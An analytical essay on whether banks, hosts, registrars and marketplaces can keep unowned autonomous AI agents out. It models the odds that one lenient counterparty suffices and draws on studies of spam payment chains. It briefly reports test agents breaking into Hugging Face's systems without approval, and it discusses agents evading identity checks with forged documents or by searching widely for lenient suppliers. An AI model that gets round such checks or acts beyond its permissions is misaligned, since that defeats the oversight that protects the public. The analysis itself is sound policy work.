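# When one lenient counterparty is enough: the weakest-link problem in keeping autonomous AI agents out of banks, hosts and marketplaces

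## What an autonomous AI agent needs from other parties

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and deals with other parties without a person approving each step. It needs a computer to run on, usually an internet address, and enough income to pay for both. Other firms supply these, and any of them can turn a customer away. Some writers on AI policy therefore expect banks, payment firms, hosting companies and marketplaces to put a practical limit on what an agent can do, however capable it becomes. Critics answer that this limit is only as strict as the least careful firm in the market. Governments and companies met the same difficulty when they tried to stop spammers, tax evaders and sanctioned states through the firms that served them.

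A counterparty is any firm or person the agent must deal with to get a service. A gatekeeper is a counterparty that can refuse or cut off a service the agent needs.

### Agents with an owner and agents without one

The legal paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "full autonomy" for AI that makes decisions and puts them into effect without human approval. It divides the autonomy of today's agents between the user, who chooses what to achieve (goal autonomy), and the agent, which chooses how to achieve it (solution autonomy). The agent picks and revises the steps, may recruit other AI systems, and can start transactions and make payments along the way. A shop or bank may therefore be dealing with a decision that no person foresaw.

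Usually somebody is still accountable for that decision. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, an opinion piece for bankers, Gorelov describes a consumer whose AI assistant checks her account every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents, so the law on who pays for the assistant's mistakes is unsettled. But the bank has her name and address and can close her account.

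An unowned agent is an autonomous agent for which no identifiable person or firm answers. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative paper about agents that run on blockchains, lists several ways an agent could become unowned: its owner dies, its owner loses the keys that give access to it, or the members of the online organisation that owns it drift away. According to the paper, the agent keeps trading in all these cases. Only bankruptcy can stop it, and it starts up again as soon as anyone tops up its funds. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines a system that earns its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner's death, until it harms someone. The paper also describes an agent built on open-source code by contributors around the world, where an owner may exist but nobody can find one.

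People may also release such agents on purpose. Hyperdimensional's 2026 newsletter essay *on the loose* reports meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who intend to do so.

An agent of this kind pays for its own operation, unlike an ordinary program that somebody forgot to switch off. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call most current agents sponsor-bound, meaning that a human supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can shut the agent down by withdrawing them. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its running costs, or $\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$. The running costs are model computation, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. It is uncertain how close agents are to funding themselves. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published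 more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but as of April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long under realistic conditions.

The Hyperdimensional essay distinguishes unowned agents from misbehaving ones. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. The essay counts those agents as rogue, but they had an owner throughout, because their weights (the numbers that make up the model) stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have switched them off. Conversely, an unowned agent might do lawful translation work. The essay argues against banning all unowned agents because a ban would push the lawful ones into crime.

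Unowned agents are the hard case for gatekeepers because so few other remedies are available. If the consumer's savings assistant causes harm, an injured party can sue her, a regulator can fine the firm that sold it, and her bank can cut off access. With an unowned agent there is nobody to sue or fine. Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is distant or hides behind shell companies. They suggest that a court might likewise seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. That seems sensible, but a court would ordinarily need help from whoever holds the funds or runs the server, so the remedy still depends on the counterparties.

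### Renting, registering and selling

Take an agent that translates manuals and writes product descriptions for small online shops. It finds some customers on a freelance marketplace and the rest through its own website, where they pay by card. No person or firm is responsible for it.

An autonomous agent needs a server to run, so before it earns anything it must rent one from a host, a company that rents out computers in its data centres by the hour or the month. The host can decline to open the account, ask for identity documents, or cap how much computing power a new customer may use. It can later suspend the server, or delete it along with whatever the agent stored there. If the agent relies on a model that an AI company operates, that company can also revoke the agent's access, which leaves the agent unable to decide anything.

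To run a website under its own name, the agent needs a domain name, which it rents from a registrar, usually by the year. The registrar can refuse the registration, require the registrant to confirm its contact details, or lock the name so that the agent cannot transfer it to another registrar. It can also put the name on hold, which stops browsers from finding the site under that name even though the server is still running. The registry, the organisation that operates a whole ending such as .com, can also put any name under that ending on hold.

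A marketplace has more ways to act against a seller than a host or registrar does. It can reject the application, require proof that the seller is a real person, remove a listing, lower it in search results or close the account. Many marketplaces also hold the buyer's money until the buyer approves the work, so they can freeze pay for work the agent has already done. An agent that loses its account also loses its reviews and has to start elsewhere with none.

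### Getting paid by card

A card payment on the agent's own website involves a longer chain of firms, and the agent may deal directly with only one of them.

A payment processor passes on the buyer's card details, reports whether the payment has gone through, and often signs up small merchants under its own arrangement with a bank. It can decline the merchant, delay payouts, hold back part of the revenue as a reserve against refunds, or end the service.

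The processor works with an acquiring bank, which receives card payments on a merchant's behalf. If a merchant takes money and vanishes, buyers reclaim their payments and the acquiring bank may have to bear the loss, so it has its own reason to be selective. It can refuse a merchant, withhold money that buyers have already paid, or terminate the contract. It can also report a merchant it has dropped to a shared list that other acquiring banks consult, which can affect whether they accept the merchant.

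A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the acquiring bank with the bank that issued the buyer's card. It normally has no contract with the merchant, so it enforces its rules through the banks. It fines an acquiring bank whose merchants break the rules, can require the bank to drop a particular merchant, and as a last resort can exclude the bank from the network.

A correspondent bank holds accounts for other banks and makes payments for them in currencies or countries they cannot reach, so the agent needs one only when its own bank cannot handle a payment directly. If the agent has an account at a small bank abroad and its buyers pay in dollars, the correspondent bank that handles the small bank's dollars can reject a single payment, freeze money where sanctions law requires it, or close the small bank's account. Closing the account cuts off all the small bank's customers from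 dollars, including the agent, even if the correspondent bank never knew the agent existed.

Cryptocurrency reduces the number of parties an agent needs. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and no bank can close the wallet. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency, because an agent has no identity as a natural person and would struggle to use ordinary banks. They also report that a growing number of model and cloud services accept it. But the shops that buy translations from the agent in the example want to pay by card, and the agent still needs a host willing to rent to it, whatever the currency.

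### What a bank asks before it opens an account

A firm uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who its customer is, before and while serving it. A bank collects and verifies a person's name, address, date of birth and usually the number of an official document. For a company, it asks for registration papers and the names of the people who own or control the business. It compares the names with sanctions lists, asks what the account is for, and then monitors it for payments that do not fit that purpose. In the United States, Gorelov notes, these duties are called the Customer Identification Program and Customer Due Diligence. Banks and payment firms generally must make such checks by law, while hosts and registrars face much lighter requirements. An honest unowned agent fails at the first step because it has no person or company to name, but a dishonest one with a stolen or borrowed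 name looks to the bank like an ordinary customer.

Several writers want to extend these checks from customers to their agents. Gorelov suggests that anti-money-laundering rules might already require American banks to link every AI agent to a verified customer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) divides "Know Your Agent" into five checks, two of which directly concern ownership: which legal person ultimately stands behind the agent, and who can pause it, revoke its permissions or remedy its mistakes. The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link between an AI system's action and a human principal "thin identity", and compares its function in regulation to that of KYC in banking. These are still mostly proposals. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025), technical schemes for identifying agents were still in early development and might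 be vulnerable to tampering, and it was too soon to say whether they would work at scale.

### Capability and power

The case for relying on gatekeepers draws on a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology* divides intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Capability is what a system can do when somebody sets it a task. The essay defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment", and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that power is what matters for AI's effects on the world.

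They went further that September in a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, and that deployment gives individuals, firms and governments many points at which to intervene. They write that many of the things that limit an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, but concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if that kind of self-improvement happens.

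Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They mostly have willing adopters in mind, such as firms and public bodies that would like to use AI but must wait for staff to learn it and rules to change. A host that turns away an unowned agent sets a different sort of limit, because it depends on a decision to refuse.

For unowned agents, the distinction between capability and power supports a narrower claim. An AI system's capability does not by itself give it power, because the system must act through institutions that can refuse it. The translating agent may translate better than any human alive, but that does not oblige any host to rent it a server.

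The weakest-link objection is that the agent needs only one host, one bank and one marketplace. If it finds a lenient one of each, willing to serve customers whom most others refuse, refusals by the rest achieve little.

How much the objection proves depends on assumptions that a formal statement has to spell out. The central quantity in any such statement is coverage, the share of potential suppliers of a service that in practice refuse a given customer. If 400 hosts could rent the translating agent a suitable server and 380 refuse, coverage is 95% and 20 hosts remain.

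The coverage fraction excludes hosts with no suitable machines. A host whose terms forbid unowned agents but which never checks counts as accepting them, because it does not refuse them in practice. Coverage also varies with the customer, since a bank may serve a company's purchasing agent but turn away an agent with nobody behind it. Each layer, meaning all the counterparties that supply one kind of service, has its own coverage figure. The agent in the example depends on one layer with many registrars and another with only a few card networks. At 95% coverage, it would have about 50 choices in a layer of a thousand firms, but one or none in a layer of five.

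## The argument that one lenient counterparty is enough

Written out in full, the weakest-link objection has five premises. They concern one agent and one kind of service, such as hosting.

1. The agent needs the service.
2. The counterparties that supply it are substitutes, so any of them would do.
3. At least one of them is lenient.
4. The agent can find a lenient one.
5. What the agent gets there is sufficient for its purposes and lasts as long as it needs.

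If all five premises are true, refusals by everyone else make no difference, and 99% coverage stops the agent no better than 10%. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false and in which layer.

### What can be said against each premise

Both sides usually grant that the agent needs the service, since that need also gives gatekeepers their leverage. *How to Count AIs* argues that an AI agent will need money, energy and above all computing power whatever its goal. The best objection is that the agent needs a function, such as a running computer or a legal identity, and may get it without using the usual kind of supplier. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) gives an example from company law. Founders often hire a corporate service provider to file their papers, and international standards require these firms to collect proof of identity.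 LoPucki calls them "merely a convenience", because a founder can file directly with the government that issues the charter and meet its lighter disclosure rules. Even if every provider refused a customer, the customer could still get a company. This objection doesn't help gatekeepers, because a coverage figure is of little use unless it counts every route to the same function, including a sympathiser with a spare computer who takes the place of a host.

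Company charters also provide the strongest support for the claim that suppliers are substitutes. The law of the place of registration determines who may control a company and what it must disclose, wherever the company trades, and LoPucki explains that a company can change its registration without moving any assets. Few other services are so interchangeable. Even a company with a foreign charter has to keep its warehouses and servers somewhere, and the government of that place can seize them. A marketplace that accepts every seller doesn't help the translating agent if the small shops buy elsewhere. Lenient firms are also likely to be poorer substitutes, because a firm that accepts whomever the others refuse attracts a bad clientele, which drives away respectable customers and partners. So there are fewer real substitutes than firms in the trade, and the difference varies greatly between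 layers.

There is good evidence that lenient firms exist, at least in company formation. A group led by the political scientist J.C. Sharman made 7,462 requests to set up a company anonymously to 3,773 corporate service providers in 181 countries. According to LoPucki, almost half of the providers did not ask for government-issued photo identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

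One reply is that other kinds of firm have more to lose than sellers of shell companies do. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that online service providers will want to trace crimes, defamation and copyright infringement committed through their services. They already require accounts even when the service is free, payment ties a user more closely to an identity, and they may well ask for more proof once they cannot tell people from agents. A seller of shell companies can hand over the papers and never see the customer again, whereas a host runs the customer's software on its own machines for months. The company figures therefore probably overstate how lenient hosts and banks are. Firms may also become less lenient under pressure from one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a system for registering AI agents, argues that each organisation that admits only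 registered agents adds to the pressure on its counterparties to register theirs. That seems plausible for firms that trade with each other, but less so for a host whose customers are mostly people whom other hosts have turned away.

The premise still holds, because a firm with a strict policy can be lenient in practice. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early statement of the gatekeeper idea, suggests that banks could restrict access for agents that carry no identifier from a trusted deployer. It also acknowledges that an agent could use a service as a person would and pass as human with forged or stolen documents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can enforce disclosure, because an undeclared agent may use the interface meant for humans, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. People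 got past similar checks long before agents did. In an earlier test, Sharman opened an online account for a Nevada company at one of the five largest American banks with an unnotarised scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. The bank's policy was surely not lenient, but coverage depends on what firms do in practice, and the bank did not refuse.

LoPucki concludes from these tests that neither criminals nor companies run by algorithms would have trouble finding a willing provider. One objection is that the police can also find any lenient firm that a stranger can find, so the firms that last have a reason to stay obscure or to deal only with people they know. Sharman's group could write to thousands of providers because an email enquiry takes almost no money or effort. Applying at random is harder when each application requires a deposit or a video interview, and a firm that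 becomes suspicious may warn others.

Even if the agent finds a lenient counterparty, it may get too little there or lose access too soon. Sharman noted that later changes in the law might have closed the sources that had offered him anonymous accounts. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the United States make sellers of large amounts of AI computing power identify their customers. The paper accepts that the scheme would miss some models used by malicious actors, because a threshold low enough to catch everything would overwhelm the authorities with information and burden the industry. Such a scheme leaves small purchases alone by design. A small purchase might be all the translating agent needs but far too little for an agent that wanted to train a large model, so this premise can be true of one agent and false of another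 in the same market.

### The chance that at least one supplier accepts

The premises about leniency and search can be put in numbers. Suppose that a layer contains $n$ suppliers and that each accepts the agent with probability $p$, independently of the others. One supplier refuses with probability $1-p$. All of them refuse with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one accepts is therefore

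$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

The inputs here and in the rest of the section are illustrative, not measured. Suppose there are 10,000 hosts and each has a probability $p$ of 0.1% of accepting the agent. On average ten accept, and the chance that at least one does is 99.995%. To bring that chance below 5%, the gatekeepers would have to reduce $p$ to about 5 in a million, roughly two hundred times lower than a level that already looks like near-universal refusal. When $p$ is small, the chance that at least one supplier accepts depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number that accept. If that number is three, the chance is already 95%.

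This calculation assumes that the agent approaches everyone. If it makes only $m$ attempts, choosing suppliers at random, its chance is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^m.$$

With $p$ still at 0.1%, an applicant who gives up after 20 refusals has a 2% chance of success. One who makes 2,000 attempts has an 86% chance. Both face the same ten lenient hosts and differ only in persistence.

At these figures the average applicant needs about 1,000 attempts. If each attempt takes half an hour, a person would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and most people would stop long before then. An agent that needs a minute per attempt would finish in about 17 hours, or sooner with several copies working at once. A market where refusals have kept out nearly all human applicants could therefore be open to an agent even if no firm has relaxed its rules.

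Gatekeepers can deter repeated attempts by charging for each one. With a non-refundable application fee of $50, 1,000 attempts would cost $50,000. The blog-writing agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week would need almost five years to earn that much at the same rate. But honest applicants would pay the fee too, and the firms most inclined to be lenient have the least reason to charge it.

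The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that suppliers decide independently. Firms consult the same lists of bad customers, buy identity checks from the same vendors and obey the same laws, so their refusals are often correlated. Suppose that half the time the agent is on a shared list and every host refuses it, and otherwise each host accepts with probability 0.2%. Any single host still accepts 0.1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 10,000 accepts falls from 99.995% to about 50%, because extra attempts are useless when the agent is on the list.

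An agent that applies to only 20 hosts still has about a 2% chance of being accepted. Correlation mostly hurts agents that apply to many hosts, so it removes much of the advantage of being able to apply widely with little effort. If all 10,000 hosts relied on the same check, they would in effect make one decision, and the agent's chance would be 0.1%. Sharing a vendor also puts gatekeepers at risk, because an agent that gets a false identity past the vendor gets past all of its clients.

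### When one closed layer is enough

The arithmetic so far favours the agent because it needs only one acceptance. An agent that needs several services has to get one acceptance in every layer, and if any layer is entirely closed to it, it fails. If layer $k$ has $n_k$ suppliers that each accept with probability $p_k$, and the layers are independent of each other, the chance of getting through all of them is the product

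$$P_{\text{chain}} = \prod_k \left[1-(1-p_k)^{n_k}\right].$$

Suppose the translating agent needs a host and a way to take card payments. There are 1,000 hosts, each with a 1% chance of accepting the agent, and two card networks, each with a 5% chance of letting its payments through. The agent is almost certain to find a host (99.996%), but its chance of finding a network is only $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. It therefore gets both about 10% of the time.

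| Illustrative change | Chance of a host | Chance of a card network | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.996% | 9.75% | about 10% |
| Each host half as likely to accept | 99.3% | 9.75% | about 10% |
| Each network half as likely to accept | 99.996% | 4.9% | about 5% |
| Each network's chance raised to 30% | 99.996% | 51% | about 51% |

Making two card networks twice as strict halves the agent's chance here, while doing the same to a thousand hosts barely changes it. Whether or not the layers are independent, the agent's overall chance can never exceed its chance in the layer that is hardest to pass. Even if critics are right that some host will always accept the agent, another layer may still keep it out.

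The chain argument works only if there is no other way to get what the closed layer provides. An agent whose customers would pay in cryptocurrency, for example, would not need either card network.

Leniency at one layer can also weaken the checks at another. LoPucki is concerned with algorithmic entities, his term for companies and other legal entities that no human controls. He builds on work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued that anyone can give an algorithm the legal powers of a company by putting it in charge of an American limited liability company. LoPucki expects the entity's legal identity to help the algorithm hide what it is when it deals with other firms. A lenient company registry could therefore make a strict bank more likely to accept the agent. As the last row of the table illustrates, if company papers raised each network's chance of acceptance from 5% to 30%,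 the agent would get through about half the time.

Sharman's earlier test gives a rough picture of a chain with two layers, company formation and banking. He approached 54 corporate service providers in 22 countries for a fictitious consulting business, without certified proof of his identity, and received 45 valid replies. Seventeen providers were willing to form the company if given a credit card and a postal address. Of those seventeen, only five offered a bank account without notarised identification, and two offered an anonymous one. Adding a bank account greatly reduced the number of willing providers, but Sharman still got his accounts.

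### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the weakest-link idea a precise form in a paper on public goods, benefits that everyone in a community shares. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, $X$, is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer drew attention to other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, which Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, restated when he corrected one of his diagrams, the smallest contribution settles the amount for everybody:

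$$X = \min_i x_i.$$

Under the best-shot rule, the outcome equals the largest contribution, $X = \max_i x_i$. If several laboratories look for the same vaccine, for instance, the outcome depends only on the most successful one, so the others' failures do no harm.

His main illustration was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone.

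Keeping an agent out resembles protecting the island from flooding, if $x_i$ is the chance that firm $i$ refuses. For the agent, access is a best-shot good, because it needs only the most generous response it receives. But the weakest-link model understates the agent's chances, because the agent can keep trying firms even when they are all equally strict. If 10,000 hosts each independently refuse 99.9% of the time, the minimum is 99.9%, yet an agent that tries them all has a 99.995% chance of getting in.

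Economic research on weakest links is encouraging in one respect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that free riding, or benefiting from others' contributions without contributing, should be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Suppose, for example, that two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. When one player contributes, the other gets 1 by contributing and 0 by holding back, and so has no reason to free ride.

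However, the agent pays a lenient host, and most of the harm falls on other people. If the player who holds back receives a fee from the agent, and that fee exceeds 1, holding back gives a higher payoff even when the other player contributes, so joint strictness is no longer a stable outcome. The experimental results probably do not carry over to gatekeepers unless a fine, the loss of valuable partners or something similar makes leniency cost the lenient firm more than it earns.

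Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects to the island example. A careful owner can build a dyke around all of his land, including the side that faces his neighbour, so that the neighbour's negligence no longer floods him. This costs more than sharing a dyke. On a square island divided between two owners, a shared dyke along the coast covers four sides, but separate dykes cover the equivalent of five, because one owner must also build across the middle. Careful firms can do something similar by refusing to deal with the lenient firm as well as with the agent. This protects them, and it may also make the lenient firm useless to the agent if that firm depends on the careful ones for something it cannot replace.

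Hirshleifer also allowed for cases between the sum and the minimum. He ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave the smaller ones more weight, so that $X = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots$. If all the weights equal one, $X$ is the ordinary sum. If the first equals one and the rest equal zero, $X$ is the smallest contribution, which is the weakest-link case. An intermediate case probably describes gatekeeping better than either extreme. The most lenient host matters most, but the agent also needs somewhere to go when that host is full, raises its prices or shuts down.

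### The unilateralist's curse, regulatory arbitrage and races to the bottom

The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ also appears in a well-known argument about well-intentioned people. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead.

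In their model, each of $N$ actors wants to act only if the initiative would benefit everyone. None of them knows its true value, $V^*$, so each relies on an estimate with a random error. If each has probability $p$ of mistaking a harmful initiative for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one does so is $1-(1-p)^N$. When the true value is $-1$ and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, four actors are enough to bring that chance to about 50%. The mistake happens because the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, even though no actor is greedy, careless or biased towards optimism.

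A lenient counterparty usually does not make this mistake. It may know why others refuse the customer and accept because the customer pays, so the remedies differ. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor becomes less ready to act alone, either by talking with the others or by allowing for the likelihood that its own estimate is the most optimistic. In one version of their model, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more, and each of four only at 1 or more. That advice might help a conscientious host that believes an unowned agent is harmless and then learns that every other host has refused it. A host that wants the money could use the same news to charge more.

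The unilateralist's curse is itself disputed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw that afflicts agents as such. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. That concession matters for gatekeepers, because a lone firm that accepts a customer may be the one that judged the customer correctly. One possible example is a firm that accepts an unowned agent doing honest translation work.

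Bostrom and colleagues add that the mathematics also covers the reverse case, in which any one party can block something that needs everyone's cooperation, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Likewise, when an agent's plan depends on several layers, one closed layer blocks it.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's affairs so that a more convenient set of rules applies. In the Centros case, which LoPucki discusses, the European Court of Justice held in 1999 that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though the arrangement allowed the company to avoid Denmark's stricter minimum capital rules. The firms and officials who deal with such a company may all be fully complying with their own law, so the lenient party is a jurisdiction. Harmonised rules would end that kind of leniency, but they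 would not have helped with the large American bank that Sharman describes, which was careless in a country that already had identity rules.

In a race to the bottom, strict parties become laxer because they lose business to lax ones. LoPucki believes that governments competing to sell company charters are in a race towards no meaningful regulation. Legislatures are reluctant to drive buyers away, and he expects a reform in one place to have little effect because most buyers would get what they wanted from another government. The weakest-link problem can exist without strict parties becoming laxer. In the example with 10,000 hosts, 9,990 could keep their standards indefinitely and the ten lenient ones would still be enough. A race to the bottom that turned ten lenient hosts into a hundred would hardly improve the chances of an agent that can try every host, but it would raise the chance of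 an agent that can try only twenty from 2% to about 18%.

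## Card payments: many banks, few that accept risky merchants

How well a layer keeps a customer out depends less on how many firms it contains than on the number of willing substitutes and the switching cost. Willing substitutes are the firms that would accept the customer. The switching cost is the money, time and lost income it takes to replace a counterparty that has cut the customer off. Researchers have measured both for the sellers behind spam email, who needed domain names, web servers and card payments much as the translating agent would.

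### From the email to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the inbox to the bank that received the buyer's money. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam messages. Some came from anti-spam companies and other partners, and the rest from spam-sending software that the researchers ran on their own machines. An automated browser visited sites on the domains behind 98% of those addresses, and another program grouped similar pages. The researchers kept the sites that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or pirated software, and traced them to 45 affiliate programmes. These programmes provide the online shop, take the payments and arrange delivery, and they typically pay spammers 30% to 50% of each sale for advertising.

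Visiting a site can reveal which company hosts it but not which bank takes its payments, so the researchers placed orders. They attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and 76 passed authorisation, the step at which the buyer's bank approves the payment. The card issuer shared its transaction records, each of which contained a number identifying the merchant's acquiring bank. The researchers spent no more than $277 in total with any one programme and ordered only goods they could lawfully buy, such as herbal products and software for which they already held a licence.

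In one example, a network of hijacked computers sent an email headed "VIAGRA Official Site". The link led to a site with a domain name from a Russian registrar and a web server in Brazil. The payment page ran on a machine in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a packet arrived from Chennai, India.

### Substitutes and switching costs in each layer

Levchenko and colleagues then estimated how much of this trade would stop, at least for a while, if the busiest firms in a layer refused it. Several layers looked vulnerable by that measure. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domain names, and one Romanian network hosted over 10% of the web servers. But a seller who loses one supplier can look for another, so they also compared the alternatives and their prices.

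| Layer | Possible suppliers in 2010 | Concentration of the spam trade | What it took to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web hosts | Thousands of companies, plus millions of hijacked computers | Largest network: over 10% of web servers | As little as $30 a month, on demand |
| Registrars | About 900 | Largest registrar: almost 40% of domain names | Under $1 a name in bulk |
| Acquiring banks | Thousands, of which 13 appeared in the test purchases | Three banks: over 95% of the advertised goods | Set-up fees, held-back revenue, and days or weeks of waiting |
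| Card networks | Two with enough Western cardholders | All test purchases used Visa | Only the other network remained |

Hosts and registrars were easy to replace even where a few of them had most of the business. Replacing a bank was harder because the bank, the card network and usually a payment processor all had to approve the merchant. The researchers also looked at middlemen who open accounts for risky merchants and found none willing to provide a working account in under five days.

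The 95% figure is an extrapolation. The researchers did not buy from every site, so they assumed that all sites in one programme used the same bank. Their purchases supported this with two exceptions. The number of banks is a minimum, since 76 payments cannot reveal every bank that would have accepted these merchants.

Even so, the figures imply very high coverage. If 2,000 banks could have taken card payments for an online shop and only those 13 would have accepted the spam trade, coverage was above 99%. The trade still carried on, as the weakest-link objection predicts.

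### How scarce the willing banks were

A merchant with a working account has no reason to open another, so the small number of banks in use does not prove that few were willing. Levchenko and colleagues tested this by placing further orders for four months. Many programmes changed banks, but almost all moved to another bank on the original list. The only new bank was Bank Standard, in Azerbaijan, which three large pharmacy programmes moved to in January 2011. When one order failed, the seller promptly retried it through two other banks, both already on the list.

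*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) extended the records to two years, covering 676 attempted orders from 40 programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. The 429 successful orders went through 30 banks, more than twice as many as the first study had found. Five of the banks handled only one or two purchases, which the researchers suspect were unsuccessful trials.

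Some of the increase must come from watching more programmes for longer, and some is displacement, in which refused business moves to counterparties or places that still accept it. In February 2011 a Latvian bank closed nearly all its accounts of this kind, and its parent company said it had bought a bank with a customer engaged in spam. Over the two years the pharmacies' payments shifted from Azerbaijan and Latvia towards Georgia and Mauritius, and some moved on to China. So 13 was too low an estimate of how many banks would eventually accept these merchants, although the sellers relied on far fewer than 30 at any one time.

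The count of banks also overstates how many independent choices the sellers had. Several of the biggest pharmacy programmes left one Azerbaijani bank for another in the same month, then moved together again later that year. McCoy and colleagues infer that these programmes shared a payment provider. If so, one intermediary had found a bank for all of them, and losing it would have hurt them all at once.

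### Why issuing banks and card networks could act

A lenient bank had good reasons to stay lenient. An ordinary shop might pay its payment provider less than 2% of sales, while a risky merchant might pay 10% or more. Providers also commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. It was also unclear whether selling these goods broke the law in the bank's own country. Levchenko and colleagues expected that persuading such banks directly would very likely take longer than sellers needed to find new ones.

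But a lenient acquiring bank cannot complete a card payment alone. The issuing bank, which provided the buyer's card, has to approve each request. Most of the buyers and their issuing banks were in Western countries. An issuing bank in the United States could stop a payment by refusing it, without having to change the practices of a bank in Baku.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed a blacklist on this basis. Each payment request includes the acquiring bank's number and a code for the merchant's type of business. In their purchases, all the software sellers and 85% of the pharmacies had the correct code, perhaps because Visa imposed heavy fines for false ones. American issuing banks could therefore have refused online payments for medicines, for example, through a listed bank without blocking payments to that bank's hotels and restaurants. Researchers could update the list with a few test purchases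 faster than a seller could open a new account. The idea was plausible because American issuers had already stopped settling certain online gambling payments, but the researchers expected a hard political fight over it.

Card networks could also put pressure on acquiring banks through their power to fine or expel them. A bank that takes card payments for thousands of respectable shops has much more to lose from expulsion than it earns from one spam pharmacy.

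The networks had this power before 2010, yet the researchers' orders kept going through, so any pressure the networks were applying then was too weak. Two changes increased it. In June 2011, Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and required any bank that signed new merchants of this kind to have $100 million in equity capital. Brand owners and payment firms had already agreed on a faster way to handle complaints, in talks in mid to late 2010 that involved the White House's intellectual property office. Under this procedure, a brand owner buys a counterfeit from a website and sends the evidence to the card network, which identifies the acquiring bank and tells it to deal with the merchant or face fines.

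### What the complaints did

Brand owners began using this procedure in earnest in November 2011. McCoy and colleagues obtained the dates of about 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes, which they could compare with their own purchases. One pharmacy programme had two merchant accounts, one in Mauritius and one in Georgia. Both disappeared within two months of a complaint, an unusually long delay. The programme opened a new account at each of the same two banks, lost those after another round of complaints, and then opened two more in China.

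To see whether this pattern was general, the researchers looked at what happened to the same programme's next order after each merchant account went out of use.

| Accounts that went out of use | Next order went through the same bank | Next order went through a different bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
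| Software sellers, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software sellers, after a complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly led banks to drop the pharmacies, but the pharmacies mostly found other banks. They were no more likely to stop selling after a complaint than after losing an account for some other reason. Software sellers stopped more often, though the 38% represents only six accounts. Some sellers who appeared to close may have learned to turn the researchers away, or may have reopened after the study ended.

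Other evidence supports the difference between the two trades. One large software company complained about every programme that sold counterfeits of its products, then pursued each new account. In late November the programme OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum for such sellers wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for cheap pirated software). A week later someone posted that all the software programmes had closed, which was an exaggeration. The timing slightly weakens the researchers' account, because a Latvian bank that several of these sellers used also collapsed in November, for unrelated reasons. But that collapse would not explain why the sellers struggled to replace the bank.

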